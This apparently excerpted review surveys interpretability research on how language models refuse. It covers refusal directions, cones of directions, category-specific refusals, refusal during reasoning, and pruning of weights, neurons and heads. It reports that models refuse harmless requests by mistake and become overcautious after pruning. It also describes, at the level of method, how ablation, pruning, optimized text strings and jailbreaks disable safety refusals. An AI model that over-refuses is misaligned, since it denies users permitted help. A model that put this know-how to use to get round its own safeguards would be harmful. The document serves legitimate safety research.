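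Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request also makes the model refuse it, as we would expect if recognition of harm leads to refusal. It should then be possible to disable refusal while leaving recognition intact, and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) seem to do this. They weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector that used this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts based on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

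Given these results, "refusal" is a better name than "harm" for the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed, which they extracted from the part of the prompt after the instruction. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposes further training to couple them. If this training works as intended, a model's recognition of harm and its refusals should become harder to separate, and an ablation that leaves recognition intact in today's models might impair it in a model trained this way.

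### Cones of refusal directions

Even setting recognition aside, there may be more than one direction for refusal. Subtracting average activations yields only one direction at each place in the network, so it can't reveal others there. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random direction and gradually adjusted it until it met two conditions. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, removing the directions they found suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference of means, and lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

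They then looked for families of such directions, called cones. A two-dimensional cone consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ of two perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂, in which neither λ₁ nor λ₂ is negative. These combinations fill a quarter of the plane. The definition excludes negative amounts because they would partly cancel the effect. A cone of *N* dimensions combines *N* perpendicular directions in the same way.

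To test a cone, the team drew 256 directions from it at random, removed each one separately, and recorded how often the model then gave harmful answers. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But as the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this began at fewer dimensions in small models. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, adding dimensions stopped helping after four. The team suggests that larger models can support larger cones because their residual streams have more dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's stream has 5,120, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's has 1,536.

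A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. If an animal makes a pigment in two steps, and each step needs an enzyme encoded by a different gene, disabling either gene removes the pigment, even though there is only one pathway. Similarly, two perpendicular directions might each be necessary for refusal because one helps to produce the other.

At first sight, being perpendicular seems to rule this out. If we remove direction v from an activation, the amount that remains along another direction r is:

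r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v)

When r and v are perpendicular, r · v is zero, so removing v doesn't change the amount of r in the activation at that point. But the next layer reads an activation that lacks v, so it may write a different amount of r.

To test whether perpendicular directions are independent, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. They removed one of the two and tracked the other's strength through every layer while the model read 128 harmful instructions. They measured strength by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Removing either direction weakened the other in the later layers, so the two were not independent.

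The team therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. This rules out cases where one direction affects refusal only by changing the other, much as geneticists rule out vertical effects.

They repeated the search with a penalty for violating this standard and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Removing any one of them suppressed refusal far more often than removing a random direction did, though each new one was generally weaker than the last. In the small Gemma model, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means. Removing several differences of means taken from different layers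 brought no such improvement. Text can also suppress these directions, so they aren't merely a by-product of editing activations. They optimized a string of text to weaken the first direction, and the string got past the model's refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has several contributors, but directions that are "independent" in this sense may still share a mechanism. Two refusal directions can leave each other unchanged and still act through the same later component. The team also trained all the directions towards the same example responses, which they had produced using the difference of means. They note that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

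### Refusing for different reasons

Both of these studies looked at how models refuse harmful requests. Assistants also decline when a question lacks necessary information, when they can't do what the user wants, or when the user treats them as a person with a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights. Six categories concerned safety, policy or professional advice, four concerned missing information or abilities, and one covered harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

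Each category's direction was computed as a separate difference of means. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety and policy directions resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or information.

Joad and colleagues take these figures as evidence of distinct directions, but the figures are also evidence that the directions share a large component. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.5 is far above chance. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because most categories used the same set of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from each tends to make the resulting directions alike.

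Adding each of the 11 directions had surprisingly similar effects. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on requests the model should refuse and at least 93% on requests it should answer. The model refuses almost everything at that strength, which could hide differences between the directions. At lower strengths, the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was still much the same, although the directions for missing abilities and information took effect a little more gradually. The directions differed most visibly in how the model worded its refusals. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while directions from incomplete requests made it express confusion.

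The difference was greater when the experimenters removed the safety direction. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the four categories that concern missing abilities or information. If all refusals depended on a single direction, those refusals should have collapsed too.

In another test, the experimenters removed one direction at a time and counted how many prompts the model stopped refusing. They also tried a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories.

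| Source of the removed direction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety requests | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 3.1% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 4.0% | 32.9% | 73.5% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other experiment, so relying on any single number would be unwise. But the mixture has a large advantage in Gemma and Llama, and in Qwen only the direction from mistaken refusals comes close to the mixture.

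A simple calculation shows why mixing might help. Suppose each category's direction consists of a shared part and a private part of equal size, and that the private parts are perpendicular to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, much as in the data. Averaging 11 of them leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the private part to about 30% of its original size. The average has a similarity of about 0.96 with the shared part, compared with 0.71 for a single category. Removing the mixture could therefore remove most of what the categories have in common, while much of the effect of removing one category's direction would be specific to that category.

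The features inside the models are consistent with this. Using sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues identified features that were active much more often when a model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. A small core of these features recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few, such as those behind legal disclaimers or terse replies to unclear questions. Adding ten refusal features together induced refusal much as the original directions had, while random sets of features had a much weaker effect. Some core features seemed to change meaning between categories, relating to harm in one and to the model's abilities in another. Joad and colleagues examined only the moment just before the response, so they may have missed features that matter earlier.

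### Questions about the model itself

If refusal has separate parts for different categories of request, it should be possible to remove one kind of refusal and keep another. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried this on a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. For each kind, they chose the 250 sparse autoencoder features most closely associated with it.

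Before any ablation, the model refused every request of both kinds. Ablating the features for harmful requests reduced refusal of those requests to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the features for questions about the model reduced refusal of those questions to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features changed nothing, and the model answered ordinary questions throughout. This is a double dissociation, and it also passes Bullinaria's stricter test, because each ablation reduced its own kind of refusal more than the other ablation did.

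The evidence is stronger for harmful requests than for questions about the model. A program measured the refusal rates by looking for characteristic phrases. Another language model judged how far each response complied with the request, on a scale from 0 to 5. On this scale, ablating the features for harmful requests raised average compliance by 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.50. The other ablation raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20, and its interval included zero. Formal refusals of these questions fell from 65% to 40% of responses, but most of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the question.

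Each percentage also comes from 20 prompts or fewer, so a single response changes it by at least five points. It is reasonable to conclude that refusals of harmful requests depend on features that the other refusals mostly do not depend on. The evidence supports the reverse claim well for how refusals are worded, but not for whether the model withholds the information.

The experimenters could control this difference in wording. They added the direction for harmful requests to the model's activations on questions about itself that it already declined to answer. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but the rate of words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With a random direction of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. One reply that had introduced the model as an AI assistant became a warning about illegal and harmful activities.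 The reverse test, adding the direction for questions about the model when the request was harmful, had a much smaller effect on wording. The list of words and phrases counted includes some such as "I cannot provide", so part of the change is a shift towards stock refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova considered whether the dissociation reflects two separate circuits for refusing or two detectors that feed one common circuit. They favour separate circuits because the two feature sets had their effects at different depths. But they sampled only three of the model's 42 layers, and in the deepest of these, ablating the features for harmful requests also made the model comply more with questions about itself. A shared final stage would produce that overlap. Joad and colleagues' common core also suggests a shared stage, so two detectors and a partly shared circuit may be the more likely explanation.

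### Refusal during reasoning

A standard chat model starts its answer right after reading the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, and any point in it could determine whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open reasoning models. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five responses from each chain, then scored each response's compliance from 0 to 1.

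The outcome depended on which chain of reasoning the models followed, so they had not settled it before they started reasoning. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all responses to a prompt, but 0.108 across responses that followed the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003, so the chain determined the result almost completely. Among prompts that could go either way, the first sentence of reasoning often decided the outcome in the DeepSeek model, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

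The team then calculated one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The cosine similarity between them was generally low, which suggests that different directions contribute to refusal at different stages. But the team averaged the reasoning direction over every token in the chain, and a chain that leads to refusal contains different words from one that leads to compliance. Some of the difference between the directions may just reflect what the model was writing about.

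Removing either direction increased compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Which direction mattered more depended on the model. On requests that all four normally refuse, removing the reasoning direction from the Llama-based DeepSeek model gave an average compliance score of 0.89, while removing the prompt direction gave 0.29. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction had a somewhat larger effect. An experimenter testing only one model and one stage could easily have concluded that refusal in reasoning models happens mainly before the reasoning, or mainly during it.

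### From particular harms to a general refusal

Even where a single direction controls refusal, several attention heads contribute to it, and their contributions depend on what they attend to in the prompt. In one small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues measured each head's contribution on harmful requests and examined the eight heads that contributed most. These heads normally attend to the request. When the researchers appended a string optimized to prevent refusal, the heads attended to the string instead, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about its level on harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect.

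*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a two-week project on what happens in the early layers of a small Gemma 2 model before it refuses. The project starts from a rough three-stage picture in which early layers determine whether the request calls for refusal, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers produce a refusal if that signal is strong. The researchers calculated how a slight change in early activations would affect the strength of the refusal direction in later layers, and looked for the features that would increase it most.

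They did this for three harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse. For a request for a strategy for hugging a person, the most influential features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, they concerned death and infectious disease, and for one about getting paid by a client, they concerned scams and concealment. The model normally answers all three questions, but when the researchers strengthened one of these features while it read the question, it refused and usually gave a matching reason. With the "scam" feature, for example, it declined to explain how to scam people. Features that would lower the refusal signal for the hugging question concerned friendly exchanges such as greetings and farewells.

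A commenter on the project fairly objected that the stated reasons are weak evidence of the mechanism, because a refusal may be determined first and the justification made up afterwards. The refusals themselves are better evidence, and so is the measured effect on the refusal direction, which was smaller for random features. But the project used only three questions, all written by hand. The researchers also added features without testing whether removing them would prevent a refusal the model would normally give, so the project shows that features for particular harms can trigger refusal, but not that ordinary refusals need them.

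Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar route in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for particular kinds of harm feed into more general features for harmful requests, which promote refusal. Their method replaces part of the model with more interpretable features and graphs how these influence one another on a single prompt. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. We can therefore accept that this mechanism exists in the model, but we shouldn't assume that it handles every refusal.

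### One control and many parts

Much of the evidence fits an arrangement in which many detectors for particular harms, missing information and missing abilities feed a common signal, and the model phrases its refusal according to what triggered it. Removing the common signal stops many kinds of refusal, but this doesn't show that refusal has only one mechanism. Removing one detector should stop only the refusals it triggers.

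The standard method for finding a refusal direction averages over a varied set of harmful requests, which keeps what they share and dilutes what is peculiar to each, as in the calculation for the 11 categories. It therefore tends to return one direction however many parts the underlying mechanism has. Adding a direction is an even worse way to count those parts. If each category's direction contains some of the shared signal, adding enough of any one of them will cause refusal. All 11 directions can then pass a test of sufficiency, although none of them is the mechanism.

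The common signal can't be a perfect bottleneck, however. Removing several representationally independent directions together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference of means, and Llama 2 recovered most of its refusals when given a system prompt, even with the single direction removed. Neither would happen if every refusal had to pass through one direction. The common signal is probably the largest of several routes to refusal, and the routes overlap enough that blocking the largest is usually sufficient.

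Refusal is therefore only partly localized. One direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests, but recognizing the harm, producing the refusal signal and choosing the words involve many components spread over many layers. Studying the direction can show how easily refusal can be disabled, but finding out whether a model would still recognize harm afterwards requires studying the other components.

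Removing the direction derived from the mixture of 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly, including some unrelated to danger. Whether this shared signal is pleiotropic depends on how we count traits, a choice geneticists also face. It is pleiotropic if declining to help with a crime and admitting that a question can't be answered are two traits, but specific if both are simply refusing. This matters to users because an assistant that has lost the shared signal may also be more likely to invent an answer when it should say that it doesn't have one.

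## Removing weights, neurons and attention heads: how separable safety is from other abilities

Removing a direction blocks a signal but leaves in place the weights that produce it and respond to it. Researchers can also remove weights by setting them to zero. This changes the model on every input, and they don't have to decide where in the text to intervene. Choosing the weights is hard because there are billions of them, too many to test one at a time. Researchers instead estimate how much each weight contributes to a behaviour and remove the highest-ranked ones together. The ranking method strongly affects how separable safety appears to be.

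### Ranking the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ranked the weights of two Llama 2 chat models twice, once by importance for refusing harmful requests and once by importance for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that ranked high only on the first list. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from zero to more than 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. They got similar results by removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%), which are simpler matrices that add up to the full weight matrix.

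They suggested that safety training is easy to undo because so few weights support it. But freezing those weights didn't help much. After a little more training on harmless examples, the model's refusals still broke down, even with two thirds of all its weights frozen. New training can apparently create a way around the original mechanism.

Orgad and colleagues adapted this method to look for weights that help a model write harmful answers, rather than weights that help it refuse. They started from pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. The loss on an answer, *L*, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer, so a higher loss means the model is less likely to write it. For each weight *W*, they calculated:

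score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here ∂L/∂W is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Removing a weight with a score of +0.1 would make the harmful answer more likely. Wei and colleagues had ignored the sign, so their method would rank these two weights equally. Orgad and colleagues removed only weights with negative scores.

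Each weight is scored separately. If two weights can do the same job, removing either one makes little difference and both score low, even if removing both would stop the behaviour.

Many weights that help a model write harmful answers also help it write anything else. To protect these, the team scored every weight again on ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign of the score, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They tried different cut-offs for the two lists on a separate set of requests. Where possible, they chose the combination that preserved the most factual knowledge while keeping harmfulness below a fixed level.

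### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

They used this method on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and on Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. A classifier scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant the answer was. Since these models normally refuse such requests, the experimenters used jailbreaks to test what the models could still write.

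Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful output, though not equally in every model. In one of the hardest tests, the experimenters disabled refusal and also supplied the first words of a harmful answer. The Llama model's harmfulness score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning lowered harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models against a jailbreak that combined translation with role play. Another jailbreak filled the prompt with invented examples of compliance. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama model was no safer than the original. With 256, its score was 44% lower, and the Qwen models' scores fell by more than 90%.

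After pruning disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or meaningless text. Their answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before, which suggests that pruning had not damaged their writing in general. Scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming also changed little.

Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. In the first, the experimenters removed random weights that matched the original set in number and size within every weight matrix. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the effect of removing this many weights depends on which ones are removed. The test isn't demanding, though, because most weights in a large model make no noticeable difference on their own.

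In a second, stricter control, the experimenters kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group on the list. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less, and the difference was largest under the strongest attacks and in the larger models. In Llama, removing the second group also damaged instruction following more than removing the top group did. The importance of the weights therefore seems to decline gradually down the list, with no sharp boundary between weights for harmful answers and the rest.

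The same weights also matter for different kinds of harm. The team ranked weights using requests for one kind of harm, such as malware, and excluded any request that also involved a second kind. They then pruned the model and tested it on the second kind. Removing weights found with malware requests greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and the pattern held for almost every pair of categories. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions.

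### Which abilities separate, and when

As a control, Orgad and colleagues used the same method to look for weights that support factual knowledge. They ranked weights by their contribution to answering 1,000 trivia questions, protected the weights needed for ordinary instructions, and tried a range of cut-offs. In all three models, harmful writing declined roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They found no setting that removed factual knowledge but left the ability to write harmful answers, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

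Harmful writing isn't separable in every model either. The team compared checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from successive training stages. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In every test, the team supplied the start of a harmful answer. For the last three checkpoints, they repeated the test with refusal disabled.

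| Checkpoint | Refusal left in place | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 47% | |
| After further training on selected text | 55% | |
| After training on long documents | 78% | |
| After learning to imitate example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After learning to prefer better answers | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The figures in the first column improve steadily, but the second column shows that much of the early improvement came from refusal. At the imitation stage, pruning mostly made the model refuse more often, and the reduction was much smaller once refusal was disabled. At the next stage, in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another, pruning also made the model's writing worse.

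Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first adds a refusal mechanism and later concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights. Results from other models partly support this. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 57% in Llama's pretrained version and by 95% in its safety-trained version, with refusal left in place. It reduced them by only 40%, with refusal disabled, in a Mistral model that had been trained to follow instructions without explicit safety training.

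The pretrained Qwen models fit this pattern less well, because pruning worked nearly as well in them as in the safety-trained versions. The team notes that these models already refused some requests, and suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal. This is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the result. The OLMo checkpoints also differ in both the amount and kind of training, so comparing them can't show that preference training caused the change. A controlled experiment would train copies of one model with and without the safety examples. Separation also varied with size among Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The smallest showed none, and the two largest showed the most.

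### Writing, refusing and recognizing harm

The same method can fill in several cells of the grid of components and behaviours. The table below shows the effects of removing the weights for harmful writing or a different set of weights for refusal. To test recognition, the experimenters asked the models whether requests were harmful. They also asked for explanations of the harm, which another language model rated from 1 to 5.

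| Model and weights removed | Harmfulness of answers | Refusal of harmful requests | Harmful requests recognized | Harmless requests called harmful | Quality of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama, harmful writing | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B, none | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
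| Qwen 14B, harmful writing | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen 14B, refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |

The experimenters gave models that still had their refusal weights the opening of an answer in every column except refusal, because these models would otherwise often decline. Qwen's original harmfulness score is low because it often went back to refusing even after such an opening.

The second and third columns show the double dissociation between writing harmful answers and refusing to write them, which also passes Bullinaria's stricter test. A model that refuses more will write fewer harmful answers, because it can't do both in a single response. This could have produced part of the result, but harmful writing stayed impaired when the experimenters also disabled refusal.

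Removing the harmful-writing weights may have affected refusal more than the refusal rate suggests. Without them, Qwen declined 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1%. It could still refuse, but it was no longer good at telling which requests to refuse.

The models could still recognize most harmful requests after losing the weights for harmful writing. Qwen recognized 90% of them. Llama recognized all of them, but it became worse at identifying harmless requests and called 32% of those harmful.

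Removing the refusal weights caused more varied damage. Llama again called many harmless requests harmful, while Qwen missed more than a third of the harmful ones. Explanations also got worse, partly because the models tended to answer the harmful request they were supposed to analyse. That tendency may be vertical pleiotropy, since a model that no longer refuses may be more inclined to answer any harmful request in its prompt. The recognition errors are harder to explain this way.

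In another version of the experiment, the team removed refusal with the older method of Wei and colleagues, which cuts about 2,600 times as many weights. Qwen then generated fluent but wrong explanations, for instance that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. In Llama, the two sets of refusal weights barely overlapped, so refusal doesn't depend on a single set.

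A weight can contribute to many directions at once, so cutting weights may well be less precise than intervening on a direction. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with the evidence from directions, where models still recognized harm after they stopped refusing.

In Qwen, the team removed the ability to recognize harmful requests while leaving most other abilities intact, but in Llama, recognition declined together with factual accuracy and coherence. A result from one model may therefore not hold in another, just as a result from one strain of mice may not hold in another strain.

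### Side effects near the boundary

Removing the harmful-writing weights had some side effects that general tests did not measure. The largest drop on those tests was in instruction following, and the pruned models became more cautious and refused too often. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

They tested for further damage by asking harmless questions about financial advice, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all the questions, but the share of responses that began with an apology rose from zero to 73% in the 14-billion-weight version and from zero to 46% in the 32-billion-weight version.

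Side effects are unsurprising here, because the team chose which weights to protect using ordinary instructions that excluded anything related to safety. Weights that help a model give legitimate answers on sensitive subjects therefore had less protection than weights for general writing. The method moves damage away from the abilities that the protective examples cover, so a general benchmark that tests similar abilities will tend to miss the remaining damage.

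This makes it hard to classify the side effect. If the same weights support both illegal and legitimate financial advice, the pleiotropy is horizontal. If pruning mainly made the model more likely to refuse, and this stopped it from giving advice it could still produce, the pleiotropy is vertical. Giving the pruned model the first words of an answer to each financial question would help distinguish the two.

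### A safety kernel shared by six languages

Researchers have ranked neurons as well as individual weights. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, looked for neurons that matter for safety in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that an MLP layer's weight matrices produce. For each language, they listed the 5,000 neurons whose activity rose most on unsafe prompts compared with safe ones, adjusting for each neuron's normal variation. They called the neurons on all six lists the safety kernel.

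The kernel contained roughly 1,000 of the neurons examined in a Qwen 3 model (0.12%) and roughly 1,400 in Llama 3.1 (0.15%). Six unrelated lists of 5,000 neurons drawn from nearly 900,000 candidates would share none, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the prompts had the same content in every language, so neurons that respond to subjects such as weapons or fraud could have appeared on all six lists without contributing to refusal.

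To test whether the neurons mattered, the team silenced them and measured how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Neurons silenced | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Random set of the kernel's size | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| Safety kernel | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Full list for each language | 76.8% | 76.4% |

The kernel is about a quarter the size of a full list, but silencing it had nearly 90% of the effect. This is good evidence that safe behaviour in the six languages depends on a small shared set of neurons. It doesn't show that the set is specific to safety, because the comparison covers only harmful answers, not general ability. Xie and colleagues also didn't first exclude neurons that serve other purposes.

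They did test general ability in another experiment, where they trained the models to be safer by changing only the output of the kernel's neurons. In Qwen, harmful answers fell to 7.5% and scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58, whereas ordinary training lowered them to 0.44. This suggests that researchers can adjust these neurons without much harm to other abilities, but removing a neuron can still destroy an ability that a small adjustment would leave intact.

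Training an equally large set of neurons chosen from English alone worked almost as well as training the shared neurons, lowering the rate of harmful answers to 8.3%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training only a few neurons, rather than from choosing neurons that all six languages share.

### Attention heads that suppress refusal

Removing a component can also strengthen a behaviour. Some attention heads seem to restrain refusal, much as myostatin restrains muscle growth. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, and applied the classifier throughout the reasoning. In these models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed about as high as in safer models,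 then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

The team calculated how much each attention head pushed the classifier towards or away from refusal at that point. Most of the push away from refusal came from a small number of heads. When the team ablated the 3% of heads with the strongest effect, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests. Without ablation, two of the models in the study gave harmful answers to 19–38% of requests, depending on the model and the test.

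Yin and colleagues interpret the high probability during reasoning as an intention to refuse that the heads later suppress. But the classifier may have been detecting harm rather than refusal, because it learned from harmful requests that models refused and ordinary requests that they answered. In that case, the models recognized the harm throughout their reasoning but never reached the point of refusing. Under either interpretation, the ablation is evidence that the heads reduce refusal, and the models' failures to refuse weren't simply failures to recognize harm.

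It is unclear whether these heads do anything else, since the ablation tests covered refusal and harmful answers but not reasoning ability. The team silenced up to 10% of heads when measuring activations, but no more than 3% when generating text, because removing many heads can make the text unusable. They acknowledge that superposition makes it hard to intervene without damaging other abilities, and recommend further training rather than ablation as a practical remedy.

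### Different sets with the same effect

If one search finds a set of components that controls refusal, another search might find a different set. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested this with rows of weight matrices, where each row contains all the weights that produce one output number. They looked for rows that encourage compliance with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones, and gave lower priority to rows that matter for language in general. Removing the selected rows should make a model refuse more.

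They ranked the rows with two attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. In Llama 3.1, removing the highest-ranked rows raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. Before the edit, the model had refused fewer than half of the requests about hate. Refusal of the matched harmless requests stayed at or below 8%.

As a control, the team removed the same number of randomly chosen rows from each layer. For one of the attribution methods, the refusal rates were:

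| Type of request | Selected rows removed | Random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

So the particular rows mattered, not just the layers they came from. But the two attribution methods chose mostly different rows. Only 3% to 6% of the rows chosen by either method were chosen by both, compared with about 0.5% for a random selection. Removing either set still made the model refuse. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that removing either set is sufficient to produce refusal, not that either set is necessary or unique. "Sufficient" has yet another meaning here, because it describes the effect of removing the rows, not what they can do alone.

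The edits also raised refusal of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the team had to remove up to 10% of all rows, and the model could no longer solve the mathematics problems at all. The larger refusal rates after these edits come from a badly damaged model, so they are weak evidence of a separable mechanism for medical or legal refusals.

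The type of harm also mattered more than it did in Orgad and colleagues' study. In a Qwen 3 model, the rows for hate overlapped heavily with those for crime, and the medical rows overlapped with the legal ones, but the two pairs overlapped little with each other. The studies are compatible if the process that determines whether a model complies varies by subject, while many of the same weights produce the harmful answers.

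Eswar and colleagues also found that a ranking can be highly consistent and still be wrong. One simple method, which ranked rows by how active they were, gave nearly the same rankings with 8 text samples as with 128. Yet removing the rows it rated least important ruined the model's ability to predict text. When the team used the method to look for rows involved in refusal, removing its top choices lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. So even when repeated searches find the same components, researchers still have to test what happens when those components are removed.

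### What a successful search can establish

Orgad and colleagues protect the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks before they remove any, so their method is designed to find a set whose removal has few side effects. Suppose that writing harmful answers requires 100 groups of weights, and that ordinary writing requires 90 of them too. The method protects those 90 and removes the other 10. Harmful writing stops because it needs all 100, while ordinary writing continues. The experimenter would see the same result if harmful writing depended only on those 10 groups.

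Protecting shared weights therefore makes a behaviour's components look more specific than they are, just as omitting lethal knockouts makes genes look less pleiotropic. It is still sensible if the aim is to remove the behaviour safely.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that ranked highest for safety without protecting any shared with other abilities, the Llama 2 model no longer refused at all, but its average accuracy also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the most important rank lowered accuracy to 0.38. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal are therefore pleiotropic, and excluding them leaves the separable 3%.

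Orgad and colleagues answer this kind of objection in two ways. First, they used factual knowledge as a control. If protecting shared weights were enough to make anything look separable, their method should have separated factual knowledge too, and it didn't. Second, they claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful writing, not that they are the whole mechanism.

The second reply is correct and settles most of the issue. The experimenters' main claim is that removing a few weights can stop harmful writing and spare most other abilities, and a separable part is enough to support that. But the weights are necessary only for the model as it stood when the experimenters removed them. After further training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to write harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right form but little usable content.

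The factual control is less decisive. Answers score higher for harmfulness when they give specific and relevant information, so a model that has lost many facts should score lower even if the weights for harmful writing are intact. This would be vertical pleiotropy, and it would appear no matter how cleanly the facts could be removed. Factual knowledge is also much broader than harmful writing. A better comparison would be a narrow, harmless behaviour that doesn't supply material for harmful answers, such as writing in verse. The team accepts that other abilities may turn out to be separable.

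The failures with harmful writing itself are stronger evidence. The method worked poorly on the pretrained Llama model, on OLMo before preference training, and on the smallest Qwen model, even though it protected shared weights in all three. The search for a separable part had the same bias in every model but succeeded only in some, so its successes must reflect something about how those models are organized.

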